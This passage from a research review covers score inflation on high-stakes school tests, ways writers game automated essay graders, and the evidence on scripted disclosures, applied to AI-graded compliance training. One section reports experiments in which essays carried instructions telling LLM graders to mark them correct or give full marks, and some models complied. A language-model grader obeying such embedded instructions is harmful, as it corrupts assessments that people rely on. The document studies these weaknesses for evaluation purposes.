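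| Reallocation | Teachers drop topics that the test leaves out | The trainee stops practicing questions about fees, which earn no points |
| Alignment | Teachers match lessons to the official standards | Practice follows the list of disclosures in the rule |
| Coaching | Pupils learn the usual format of the questions | The trainee learns that the grader ignores speed |
| Cheating | A teacher gives pupils the answers | The trainee reads out a reply that someone else wrote |

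Supporters of high-stakes testing want the first three, and nobody defends the last. Whether the other three are acceptable depends on the details. For example, it is sensible for a trainee to skip small talk to practice the disclaimer, but not to skip the section on surrender charges.

Koretz argued in Education Week (2008) that an aligned test can still produce inflated scores. If teachers drop other material that matters for the conclusions people draw from the scores, the scores will rise more than they should. He added that this kind of preparation requires someone to know roughly what content, format and scoring to expect, as they do with most tests.

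### Kentucky and Texas

To check whether scores are inflated, researchers compare them with results on a second test of the same subject that nobody had a reason to prepare for. In the United States they usually use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils. Schools gain nothing from good NAEP results, and the test can cover a wide range of material because each pupil answers only some of the questions.

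Kentucky introduced a state test called KIRIS in the early 1990s as part of a reform that included cash incentives. In a single year, the average index across five subjects rose from 26.4 to 33.2 in fourth grade and from 27.9 to 38.4 in twelfth grade (Education Week, 1994). Scores were still rising in every subject in 1997, according to *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997).

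In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that the teachers they surveyed credited pupils' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Koretz later counted Kentucky among the most serious cases of score inflation in the research literature in his *Education Week* article.

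Texas had an even more celebrated rise in scores, on a test called the TAAS. Pupils had to pass it to finish high school, and it affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000), a paper from the research organization RAND, compared gains on the TAAS with gains on NAEP. It measured them in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. In a Tennessee study, small classes rather than large ones raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

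Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores in Texas rose by 0.31 to 0.49 on the TAAS, the state test, depending on the racial group. On NAEP, the federal test, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of color, about the same as in the rest of the country. By 1998 the gap between black and white pupils was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP. An official who relied on the TAAS would have concluded that the gap was shrinking, while on NAEP it was growing slightly.

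The researchers did not establish the cause, but they suspected narrow test preparation because the state published each year's questions and the next year's looked very similar. Teachers in low-scoring schools, which tend to have more poor and minority pupils, had reported preparing for the test more often, which could make the racial gap appear to close.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the TAAS. Pupils who did well on one test tended to do well on the others, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 between the TAAS and the rest. School averages on the three added tests were also closely correlated with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88, but school averages on the TAAS were almost unrelated to any of them, at −0.07 to 0.21. If that pattern were general, a score could still help to tell individuals apart while being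 nearly useless for comparing schools or call centers.

The pattern Klein and colleagues found in 20 schools probably isn't general. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that a sample of 20 schools, not chosen to be representative, can show any peculiar pattern. Klein and colleagues had expected schools with more poor pupils to do worse. On the TAAS, this was true across all Texas schools but not in their 20. *RAND versus RAND* also said it was unsurprising that pupils improved more on a test aligned with their own state's curriculum. An earlier RAND team, using all seven NAEP tests from 1990 to 1996 and adjusting for pupils' backgrounds, rated Texas's progress highly.

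The objection about alignment is partly right. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, noted that even real learning will not carry over fully to a test designed for a different purpose, so comparing gains on two tests is informative only when the difference is very large. In Texas reading, the state test showed at least twice the gain that NAEP did. That difference seems large enough to reject the state's figure, but not to determine how much of it came from coaching.

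### The size of the discrepancy today

Texas and Kentucky became famous for their large gains, so they are a poor guide to the typical state. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) made the comparison for all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 2009 to 2024. It used two-year changes in reading and math in grades 4 and 8, leaving out the pandemic period and any state test that had changed in the meantime, which left 628 pairs of trends.

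On average, scores on the state tests rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years. Since 2015, state scores have risen by an average of 0.041 every two years, while NAEP scores have fallen slightly. Over four years the gap would come to about 0.1, compared with roughly 0.2 to 0.3 in the Texas reading scores. Two earlier studies cited in the paper each found a gap of 0.08 over two years, one in 26 states from 2003 to 2005 and the other in four states in the 1990s. The average gap does not distinguish score inflation from the innocent explanation that state tests match what the state's schools teach.

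Inflated scores were still informative. After allowing for measurement error, the researchers estimated the correlation between state and NAEP trends since 2015 at 0.61, though it could be as high as 0.87 if the state results contain more error than they assumed. NAEP's own trends are noisy because it tests only a sample of pupils. Discounting the state trend and pulling it towards the average gave an estimate closer to the true change on NAEP than NAEP's own reported change, with a typical error of 0.025 against 0.046. Someone who knows how far to discount a coached score can learn a lot from it, but working out the discount requires results from the other test as well.

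### Cheating

Most inflation probably comes from people who think they are doing their jobs, but some comes from deliberate cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving test answers to her geography classes to improve her own rating.

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated how common cheating by teachers and administrators was in Chicago's public schools. Their algorithm flagged classrooms that had both unexpected jumps in test scores and suspicious patterns in pupils' answers. The data were Iowa Test scores for pupils in third to seventh grade, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* The algorithm indicated serious cheating in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. When the flagged classrooms took a closely supervised retest,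 their scores fell, which is good evidence that the algorithm was finding real cases.

The estimate is a minimum because careful cheats would leave fewer traces. Jacob and Levitt also found that the amount of cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, and they warned in particular about "bright line rules" such as a fixed pass mark. A firm sets such a rule when it lets staff speak to customers only after they reach a certain AI score, and the managers who need those staff on the phones have a reason to help them reach it.

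### What the tests improved

There were also real gains. The clearest in Texas was in fourth-grade math, where NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, well above the national increase. Coaching for the TAAS is unlikely to explain a rise that large on a different test. TAAS scores rose even more, so the state's figure for the gain was too high, but pupils had learned a good deal of math.

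Koretz, who has spent much of his career documenting score inflation, accepts that something similar happened nationally. In *A Realistic Perspective on High-Stakes Testing*, published in Education Next, he calls improved math the only large benefit of holding schools accountable for test scores. He regards reading as a failure, because schools had emphasized it just as much for decades. Other writers describe the reading trends more favorably.

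One likely reason for the difference is that children learn most of their math at school, where tests can direct teaching, while reading depends on vocabulary and general knowledge that they also pick up elsewhere. If so, scores help most when the skill is narrow and the trainer controls most of the learning. Learning which disclosures a rule requires, and when, resembles learning arithmetic, while noticing that a client has misunderstood the product is closer to reading.

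A few researchers reject the link between stakes and inflation altogether. *Source of Lake Wobegon* tests the strong claim that high stakes alone cause artificial gains, on the grounds that gains would then be unrelated to other factors such as lax security. It finds no support for the claim. But stakes and lax security could easily work together, because teachers are unlikely to exploit a test unless they have something to gain and the test is easy to cheat on.

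### What carries over to AI-graded training

AI graders resemble school tests most in their predictability. A teacher in Texas saw one set of questions a year and had to guess at the next, while a trainee with a practice tool can see her score after every call, often with a list of the phrases she missed, and try again a minute later. The economist Derek Neal argues that the design features that make a test reliable also let coaching raise scores. This problem is acute with AI graders because following the vendors' advice to ask only what a transcript can prove makes scores more consistent but also makes it clear to trainees exactly what to say. Neal recommends separate assessments for separate purposes, which for a firm would mean not using the practice score to decide who is competent.

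Published agreement between AI graders and human raters is weak evidence that the graders stay accurate when people train against them. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, stress that evidence of a test's validity from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using it for accountability. The pupils in the grading studies wrote their essays for other purposes and had not spent weeks practicing to score well with a language model. A grader could agree closely with human raters on those essays but much less closely on work by people who had learned how it scores. Writers have done this with automated essay scoring systems before.

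Practice scores could have these effects even though nobody loses a job over one bad rehearsal. Koretz told Tes, a British education magazine, that formal rewards and punishments are unnecessary, as long as teachers believe that scores are what will matter for them. Trainees whose practice scores go to a manager have good reason to believe this. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test based accountability in schools* describes "bubble students", pupils near the cutoff who get extra attention because moving them is the easiest way to improve the figures. If training has a pass mark, supervisors could easily treat trainees the same way, at the expense of those far below it.

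AI-graded training differs from school testing in other ways. In schools, teachers did most of the gaming, and pupils learned whatever resulted. In AI-graded training, the trainee chooses how to practice and receives the score, so the curriculum may narrow by trial and error without anyone deciding to narrow it or noticing that it has. On the other hand, a trainee can't change answers on an answer sheet, and software can vary the simulated customer on every attempt, which a printed test cannot do. This variety helps only if the rubric responds to it, because a trainee who can use the same four sentences for every customer will still learn only those four.

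The biggest difference from state tests is that part of the rubric may be the skill itself. No state test covers everything in a math course, so preparing only for the test always leaves something out. But when a regulator prescribes a sentence word for word, practicing that sentence is learning the job, and a higher score for it mostly reflects greater skill. Score inflation comes from the rest of the rule, such as the requirements that a communication be balanced and not misleading. A total score that combines both kinds of item can therefore rise because of a real gain in skill without showing whether customers understand more.

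Scores on easy items also bunch at the top. In the 20 Texas schools, 9 percent of pupils answered at least 95 percent of the TAAS math questions correctly, and only a few did that well on any of the other tests. Scores on compliance rubrics with a handful of yes-or-no items should bunch sooner. Once they do, the scores cannot be used to tell a competent agent from an excellent one, or from one who has memorized the list.

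Schools at least had NAEP, with results going back decades and staff who had no stake in the outcome. Most firms have no equivalent, so nobody knows how much to discount their practice scores. Theories of inflation also predict, as reardon and colleagues note, that the gap will be widest in the early years of a new testing program, when people are still learning the test. A firm that reports a steep rise in scores from a three-month pilot of an AI grader has measured only that early period.

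## What automated writing feedback improves and how writers game it

Schools have used software to score essays for decades, and much of it also tells writers what to fix. As in AI-graded compliance training, writers get a score and advice within seconds and can revise straight away. Researchers have also tested some students again after the feedback stopped, which gives them evidence that most firms lack. Where an essay score decides who gets a university place or a visa, writers have worked hard to fool the software.

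### What students keep

*Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?* (*Assessing Writing*, April 2026) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 33 experiments and near-experiments from 2011 to the end of 2024. The participants were secondary-school and university students writing in five European languages. Some of the tools mainly corrected grammar and spelling, while others used generative AI to comment on the whole text. Overall, the feedback improved students' writing by g = 0.36.

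The *effect size* g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that researchers can combine studies that graded essays on different scales:

g = c × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores with and without the feedback, and s is the standard deviation of the scores. The factor c corrects for the tendency of small studies to overstate differences. With n students in total, c equals 1 − 3 / (4(n − 2) − 1), or 0.98 for a study of 40 students. If essays written without feedback average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.36 would raise the average to 63.6, and a typical student who had the feedback would outscore about 64 percent of those who did not.

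The average combines gains on surface features, such as grammar and spelling, with gains on deeper features, such as structure, content and coherence. Both were 0.31 at the end of the feedback, but at a later follow-up the gain was effectively zero (−0.02) on surface features and 0.54 on deeper ones.

The surface result is what we would expect if students mostly accepted the software's corrections. A student who clicks on the suggested spelling gets a better essay but may not learn the spelling. Similarly, an adviser who follows feedback to replace "guaranteed" with "protected" may improve the text without learning what was wrong with the original word.

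The gains did not shrink once the software was gone, as they should have if they came from exploiting it. This suggests that people who train with software learn more than how to exploit it. The gains may not have grown either, since studies often skip the follow-up and the later average probably comes from a smaller and different set of studies. The result may also depend on low stakes, because students in a writing course have little reason to game a grammar checker.

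Feedback from Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, and Pigai, a Chinese essay-scoring service, produced statistically significant gains, but feedback from ChatGPT did not. The differences between types of tool were not significant, so this does not show that ChatGPT's feedback was worse. ChatGPT had been public for only two years when the review period ended, and language models have improved a great deal since.

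Each customer is a new writing task, so the most discouraging finding for employers is that students carried little of what they had learned over to new tasks. An earlier meta-analysis, *Automated feedback and writing* (Fleckenstein et al., 2023), suggests the opposite. It pooled 20 studies with 2,828 learners and found an average effect of 0.55. The effect was 0.65 when students wrote something new, but 0.27 and not significant when they revised a text they had already written. Fleckenstein and colleagues had not expected this, and the difference could be due to chance, as could the drop from 0.57 straight after the feedback to 0.27 at a later follow-up.

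Results also vary so much between studies that the average is a poor predictor of how well any one program will work. Fleckenstein and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −1.02 and 2.12. Courses of more than two sessions had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.18 for shorter ones, which suggests that one or two sessions are not enough.

Most firms would use the software to replace or supplement a supervisor, so they also need to know how it compares with people. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, collected 41 studies, with 4,813 students, that compared AI feedback with feedback from teachers or other students. In the eleven articles that compared how well students performed afterwards, AI had a small advantage of 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60.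 Kaliisa and colleagues conclude that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback, but the interval also allows for a sizeable advantage for AI or a slight one for people. Only five of the 41 studies used generative AI, because the search ended in January 2024.

### The FeedbackWriter trial

A randomized trial shows how much the choice of measure matters. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied 354 students in an introductory economics course at an American public university. Each student wrote a draft, received comments from a teaching assistant and revised the draft. For half the students, the assistant wrote comments in the usual way. For the other half, a system called FeedbackWriter checked the draft against each item in the instructors' rubric and suggested a comment, which the assistant could use, edit or ignore. The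 groups swapped for the second assignment.

The rubric covered economic reasoning, not style. One item was whether the student had explained that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. Assistants using FeedbackWriter wrote an average of 286 words of comments per essay, compared with 157 without it, but didn't save any time. After adjustment for the quality of first drafts, their students' revised essays scored about 5 percentage points higher, or roughly two more rubric items, an effect size of 0.50.

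Those scores came from a language model that judged each item with the same procedure FeedbackWriter used for its suggestions. The model matched 85 percent of 2,100 judgments by a human expert. But the students were revising to satisfy the same list of items that the model then scored, much as staff do when their employer uses one rubric for both practice and live calls.

Students then took a separate test of what they had learned, graded by people who did not know which feedback each student had received. They averaged 59 percent with FeedbackWriter and 56 percent without it, and the adjusted difference was not significant. The adjustment held the quality of the final essay constant, which could hide learning that came from writing a better essay, but the trial's figures imply that this would add only about half a percentage point. Lu and colleagues suggest that a single revision gave students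 too little practice with each idea.

An essay can improve without the student learning much. One rubric item required the term "substitutes in consumption", and one student had written only "substitutes". The assistant accepted the system's comment and added a question about what kind of substitutes the goods were. A student can earn the point by adding the two missing words, even without understanding them. Trainees can do the same with compliance rubrics that require a particular term.

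The assistants overturned 11 percent of the system's judgments about whether an essay met a rubric item. They corrected more than four per essay on the first assignment but fewer than one on the second, which had a more explicit rubric. The trial had no group that received the AI's comments unchecked, so it cannot show how much the human checking helped.

### Nonsense essays and keyword lists

Students in that course had no reason to fool FeedbackWriter, but applicants to American graduate schools have more at stake on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE). Its maker, ETS, used a program called e-rater to produce one of the two scores on each essay. Defenders of such software accepted that expert writers could trick it but said that students could not.

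The writing scholar Les Perelman and three colleagues tested this with BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words, such as "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" Perelman's *BABEL Generator* lists 38 of the program's essays that e-rater scored through a practice website. Sixteen received the top score of 6, 18 received a 5 and the other four received a 4. The site's comments on such essays praised their "clear and insightful position on the issue". Length seems to have helped, since the four essays that scored 4 all had fewer than 540 words and every essay that scored 6 had at least 896.

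ETS confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) generated 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 real exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as suspicious. The 2016 version was somewhat stricter but still scored them much too high.

This happened because e-rater measures features such as grammatical errors, word length, rare vocabulary and sentence variety, multiplies each by a weight and adds them up, much as an additive compliance rubric does. BABEL essays had hardly any errors and very unusual vocabulary, so they collected points on many features at once. Their vocabulary values lay outside the range of real essays, but a weighted sum only gets larger when a feature is extreme and does not account for odd combinations of features.

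The same oddness made the essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's own features, and it separated BABEL essays from real ones without error in a test of 41,260 essays. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged 90 across five writing tasks, though the paper's abstract gives only the 76 from one task. Human raters had already given 89 of the 90 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score.

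Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that their detector stops only one tactic. Students are unlikely to write like BABEL in an exam, and a little nonsense in an otherwise sensible essay would be harder to find, though it might also raise the score less. In an earlier experiment they describe, replacing up to 5 percent of the words in GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms left 80 to 90 percent of e-rater's scores unchanged. BABEL is good evidence that e-rater did not measure meaning, but weak evidence that ordinary students could take advantage of this.

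Schoolchildren have exploited a simpler grader. In 2020 the technology site The Verge reported on pupils taking online courses from Edgenuity, an American company whose software looked for keywords in short written answers. One boy wrote a couple of sentences, added a string of words loosely connected with the topic and received full marks. He only had to guess which words a good answer would contain. Software that checks call transcripts for required phrases has the same weakness.

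### Essays with gaps

Memorized templates are a more realistic threat than BABEL, because real test takers use them and can prepare them at home. The fullest account comes from Pearson, which runs the Pearson Test of English (PTE). Universities, employers and immigration authorities rely on English tests like this one, so a score can decide where someone may study, work or live. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Pearson tried to catch the templates and how test takers responded.

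Memorizing a complete essay helps only if the exam asks a matching question, and large exams draw on many questions. A template avoids this problem by leaving gaps for the topic. Forums, influencers and test-preparation companies offer templates online as a sure way to a high score.

One template has more than 200 fixed words and only four gaps, which the test taker fills with nouns. It begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world" and continues with claims that the topic makes people more productive, broadens their horizons and teaches them perseverance. A test taker could use it for an essay on remote work, zoos or free museums. The fixed text supplies most of what a scoring program rewards, including advanced vocabulary, linking phrases, varied sentences and few mistakes.

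The obvious way to detect templates is to train a classifier on examples of templated and honest essays. Such a classifier tends to learn the particular templates in its examples and miss new ones. Pearson therefore gave its detector a list of known templates, which staff can extend without retraining anything. The detector works as follows:

1. It cuts each template into short pieces, because test takers often combine parts of several templates.
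2. It moves a small window along the response and compares each stretch of words with the template pieces and with the exam question. It accepts near matches, so changing a word or two does not hide a copied phrase.
3. It counts the words that match no template, the words that do not copy the question, and the words that do neither. The last group is the best estimate of what the test taker wrote independently. The detector records each count both as a number and as a percentage of the response.
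4. A classifier trained on human judgments uses these six figures to decide whether the response relies heavily on templates.

Pearson's raters had sorted responses by whether they contained little or no templating, some, or a lot, and the detector flags only those with a lot. It should therefore not flag an otherwise original essay that includes a few memorized phrases.

Samant and colleagues tested the detector on 106 responses, 55 of which the raters had put in the most templated group. It flagged 32 responses, all from that group, so its *precision*, the share of flags that were correct, was 100 percent. It missed the other 23, so its *recall*, the share of heavily templated responses it caught, was 58.2 percent. Pearson set the detector cautiously, preferring to miss some templates rather than penalize an honest test taker.

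The test had perfect precision, with no false alarms among 51 responses, but in so small a test the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. In an exam where few people used templates, many flags would be wrong at that rate, as with breaches on live calls. Pearson reduces this risk by checking a sample of flagged responses by hand before putting a new version into use.

The human labels were uncertain too. In a separate exercise with 4,000 responses, two readings agreed only 77 percent of the time on whether a response contained a template. Raters usually gave a test taker the benefit of the doubt when they first saw a template and recognized it only after reading nearly identical sentences several times. For the same reason, a supervisor who listens to one call per agent could easily mistake a stock reply for a thoughtful answer.

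### What test takers did next

After Pearson released the first version of the detector, the share of responses it flagged fell steadily. Recent responses and social media showed that many test takers had switched to new templates. Influencers told their followers that the "algorithm had changed" and that "PTE banned templates". Pearson added the new templates to its list, developed ways to find others automatically and released an update. The share of flagged responses jumped and then fell again, and the same happened after later releases.

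Samant and colleagues removed the percentages and dates from their published graph, which covers several months, so outsiders can't tell how quickly test takers adapted or how much of each jump lasted. The pattern still shows that, without updates, a detector is probably most accurate when it is released. Pearson's recall of 58.2 percent is therefore a poor guide to how many templates the same version would catch six months later.

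Some of the online advice improved. Video makers increasingly warned test takers that a template alone would not get a high score, and advised them to write about the actual question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words, and use correct English in the text they added. Someone who follows all this advice is doing much of what the exam is meant to measure.

This is roughly what Kleinberg and Raghavan's model predicts, because the detector made the shortcut slower by requiring more original text. But the evidence for the change is informal. Samant and colleagues do not report the number of videos or measure whether test takers' English improved. People who follow the advice they describe would still use templates and only fill in the gaps better.

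Pearson has since given people a larger part in the scoring and added two speaking tasks, one of which asks test takers to respond to a situation. It said that from August 2025 human experts would work alongside its AI to detect copied or unoriginal responses. Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* says the experts use the same rating scales as the AI. They also receive the detector's findings, such as how much of a response is original, according to Pearson material quoted in *more on templates and human raters*, a post on the test-preparation blog TOEFL Resources. People should recognize an empty essay more readily than e-rater did, although anything the scales leave out will still earn no credit.

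### Language models as graders

Language models take account of how words fit together, so nonsense and keyword lists should work less well on them, though that depends on how developers use the model. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, could fool a fairly small language model tuned to score essays simply by repeating an essay's text. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tried the same trick on a grader with a different design and found that it changed scores by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6.

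In their system, models from the GPT-5 family look for specific behaviors in an answer, such as proposing a way to settle a disagreement. A simple formula then converts the results into a score from 1 to 5. The test asks students how they would handle awkward situations, for example a quarrel between two leaders of a group project, so it is more like a compliance role-play than an essay exam. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 real answers in several ways and rescored them.

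| Change to the answer | Average length in words | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Added a sentence naming the skill tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| Added a summary of the scenario | 96 | 3.12 |
| Added a stock sentence | 66 | 3.28 |
| Moved to another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Moved to a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 |

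Padding answers did not raise scores, and repetition lowered them. The only change that clearly helped was adding the stock sentence "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational ..." It raised scores by only 0.16 standard deviations, but it fits almost any question and takes a minute to learn. Scores also became less spread out, which suggests that weak answers gained more from the sentence than strong ones.

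When an answer was submitted to a question about a different skill, it lost most of its points, as it should. But when it was submitted to another question about the same skill, it kept about two-thirds of the points it had earned above the minimum. Someone who memorized one good answer about collaboration could therefore get a passable score on other questions about collaboration.

Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and they tried only one stock sentence. They also made the changes themselves, to answers that students had written in good faith. Trainees who practice against a grader fifty times could find phrases that work better.

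Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, tested something closer to the Edgenuity trick. They replaced pupils' answers to science questions with non-answers such as "I don't know", claims that the answer was excellent, or instructions to mark it correct. Their grader, an openly available model from 2024, rejected more than 90 percent of these.

The model sometimes wrongly marked an answer correct when it consisted only of the word "solution", after working out a justification from the reference answer in its instructions. A compliance grader whose instructions include the full text of a disclosure could similarly give credit to a trainee who said only a fragment of it.

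Other models are more likely to obey instructions written into an essay. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), adding a sentence that told the grader to give full marks raised GPT-4.1's scores on all 100 essays tested, by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. Trainees who practice by text chat could also type such a sentence, though anyone who read the transcript would notice it.

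Together, these experiments suggest that current language models resist the crudest tricks fairly well, as long as developers guard against hidden instructions. The tactic most likely to keep working is using plausible sentences that fit any occasion. Reviewers would also find this tactic the hardest to object to, because each use of it looks reasonable.

### A template and a required disclosure

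Like an essay template, a required disclosure is a memorized text, sometimes with blanks to fill in, that a speaker can recite without understanding. Under the 2023 version of the Medicare rule, for example, sellers who represented some of the insurers in an area recited fixed sentences and filled in how many insurers and plans they offered.

The comparison fails because the essay and the disclaimer have different purposes. An English exam includes an essay to test whether the test taker can write one, so borrowed sentences defeat its purpose. The Medicare rule prescribes sentences to ensure that callers receive certain information, and an agent who recites them from memory complies with that part of the rule. A template detector with no exception for the disclaimer would penalize her for complying.

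The comparison works better for the unscripted part of a call. An agent who tells every customer that the plan documents cover their question is using a template in Pearson's sense, because the reply would fit any question. A firm could use Pearson's method by removing the prescribed text from a transcript and examining what remains. This would be easier for the firm, which already knows the prescribed text, than for Pearson, which had to search the internet for templates.

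But repeated wording can be fine, even in the unscripted part. An agent who has found a clear way to explain surrender charges should use it with every customer who needs it. If the firm rewarded original wording, she would have a reason to replace a good explanation with a worse one. Counting original words would not distinguish her from the agent with the stock reply, but checking whether each reply contains the fact the customer asked for would.

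## What scripted disclosures do for listeners and to speakers

If an AI grader rewards trainees for reciting required disclosures, it matters whether hearing them helps customers and whether giving them changes how the speaker treats customers afterwards. Most of the evidence comes from police warnings, printed notices and laboratory games, and little from sales calls.

### What people understand of a warning

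American police must give the Miranda warning, which covers the rights to silence and to a lawyer, before they question someone in custody. A review of 945 federal, state and county jurisdictions found 866 versions of the warning, between 21 and 408 words long, according to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Miranda warnings*. The education needed to understand them ranges from second grade to beyond college.

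Many people cannot explain the Miranda warning. MacNeal (2023), in *The Right to Understand Your Rights*, reviews earlier research and reports that 20 to 30 percent of adults could not paraphrase it. *A Comparison of Miranda Procedures* tested spoken and written versions on recently arrested people in a county jail and found surprisingly low comprehension of most versions. The Massachusetts Bar Association reports that, among 107 defendants with mental disorders, the most impaired quarter understood only about 24 percent of the warning. A broker's clients are calmer and usually healthier than people under arrest, so they would probably miss less. But most Americans have heard the Miranda warning many times on television, which is not true of any financial disclosure.

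People are also poor judges of what they have missed. Palo Alto University's *Most Americans Do NOT have a Complete Understanding of their Miranda Rights* describes a study that asked people to recall the five parts of the Miranda warning. In the study, 87 percent of people mentioned the right to silence and 80 percent the right to a lawyer. Those who rated their own knowledge highly recalled more but were unaware of their gaps. A trainee who asks "Do you understand?" and hears "yes" has therefore learned very little about whether the listener understands, though a grader could easily count the exchange as a check on understanding.

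Adolescents who received a Miranda warning rewritten for their age knew and understood more, according to *Measuring Youth's Knowledge, Comprehension, and Appreciation of Miranda Warnings*. On appreciation, roughly whether they grasped what the rights meant for them, the rewritten warning did better than only one of the two ordinary versions. Rogers, Hazelwood and colleagues argue that the law aims for comprehension, because the Supreme Court wants suspects "clearly informed" and has never taken a formalistic approach to the language.

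Financial disclosures demand more of the listener, who has to use the information to make a decision. *Disclosure* (2019), a collection of case studies from the Australian and Dutch financial regulators, ASIC and AFM, cites experiments by the economist Pete Lunn and colleagues. People in these experiments became strikingly bad at telling good deals from bad ones once they had to weigh more than two or three features. Good education and numeracy helped only slightly. So a trainee could state an annuity's fees, surrender period, guaranteed income and death benefit clearly, simply and correctly, and the client might still have no idea whether to buy it, because the annuity itself is complex.

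The regulators conclude that disclosure is "necessary, but not sufficient" and can backfire. Their examples include disclosures that increased trust in advisers with a conflict of interest and others that reduced credit card repayments. They warn that each case study is specific to its product and setting, and their definition of disclosure covers documents and warnings more than conversation. They also list benefits that don't depend on customers understanding a disclosure when they receive it. For example, journalists and competitors can use the information to compare products, and a customer can look it up later in a dispute. These benefits are good reasons to insist on accurate wording even when few customers understand it.

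### A disclosure that changed borrowing

The best counterexample comes from payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that are due on the borrower's next payday and that many people renew. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing* (Bertrand and Morse, 2017) summarizes a field experiment that the two researchers published in 2011. They had short messages printed on the envelopes that payday stores used to hand over the cash, according to *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a Credit Slips blog post on the study.

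One type of message added up the dollar fees a borrower pays by repeatedly renewing a loan. Another compared costs using the annual percentage rate (APR), and a third described how long borrowers typically take to repay. According to *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, the messages reduced borrowing per pay cycle.

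| Message on the envelope | Fall in borrowing per pay cycle | Percentage fall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fees in dollars, added up | $55 | 23% |
| Comparison of APRs | $38 | 16% |
| Typical repayment pattern | $28 | 12% |

Bertrand and Morse also give a smaller figure for the dollar message, an 11 percent fall in the take-up of later loans over four months. The two measures differ because people can keep taking out loans but borrow less each time. Most of the borrowing continued on either measure.

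The dollar message might work because it adds up fees that borrowers would otherwise have to total themselves. Suppose a borrower pays $45 to borrow $300 for two weeks and renews the loan five times. She has then paid $270 in fees and still owes the $300. Each fee was disclosed to her, but the message gave her the total, shortly before a decision she would face again in two weeks.

Two features of this trial limit what a firm can learn from it about scripted speech. The message was in print, so no employee could rush it or play it down. The experiment also held the lenders' behavior fixed, as Credit Slips points out. A lender that disliked the result could change its products or sales talk, and experiments on advisers suggest that people do respond this way.

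### Advice about a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when advisers must disclose a conflict of interest. The fullest account is in Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The experiment used 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and went like this:

1. The researchers randomly made each student an adviser or an estimator. The estimators had to guess the value of the coins in six jars, one jar at a time.
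2. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and did not know the range.
3. The adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to an estimator. The estimator then made a guess.
4. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they were more than $5 out.
5. One group of advisers was paid on the same basis, so their interests matched the estimators'. The other advisers earned more the further the guess was *above* the true value, up to $5.50.
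6. Half of the advisers with this conflict had it disclosed, in large bold type just under their advice. The others did not.

Advisers also recorded their private estimates of each jar's value and earned a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could see how far the advice departed from honest opinion. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Interests aligned | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
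|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest inflated their advice by about $3 over their private estimates when the conflict was undisclosed, and by about $7 when it was disclosed. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who did not, too little to offset the $4 increase. With disclosure, estimators' errors were 30 percent larger and advisers earned more. Estimators earned about a fifth less, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

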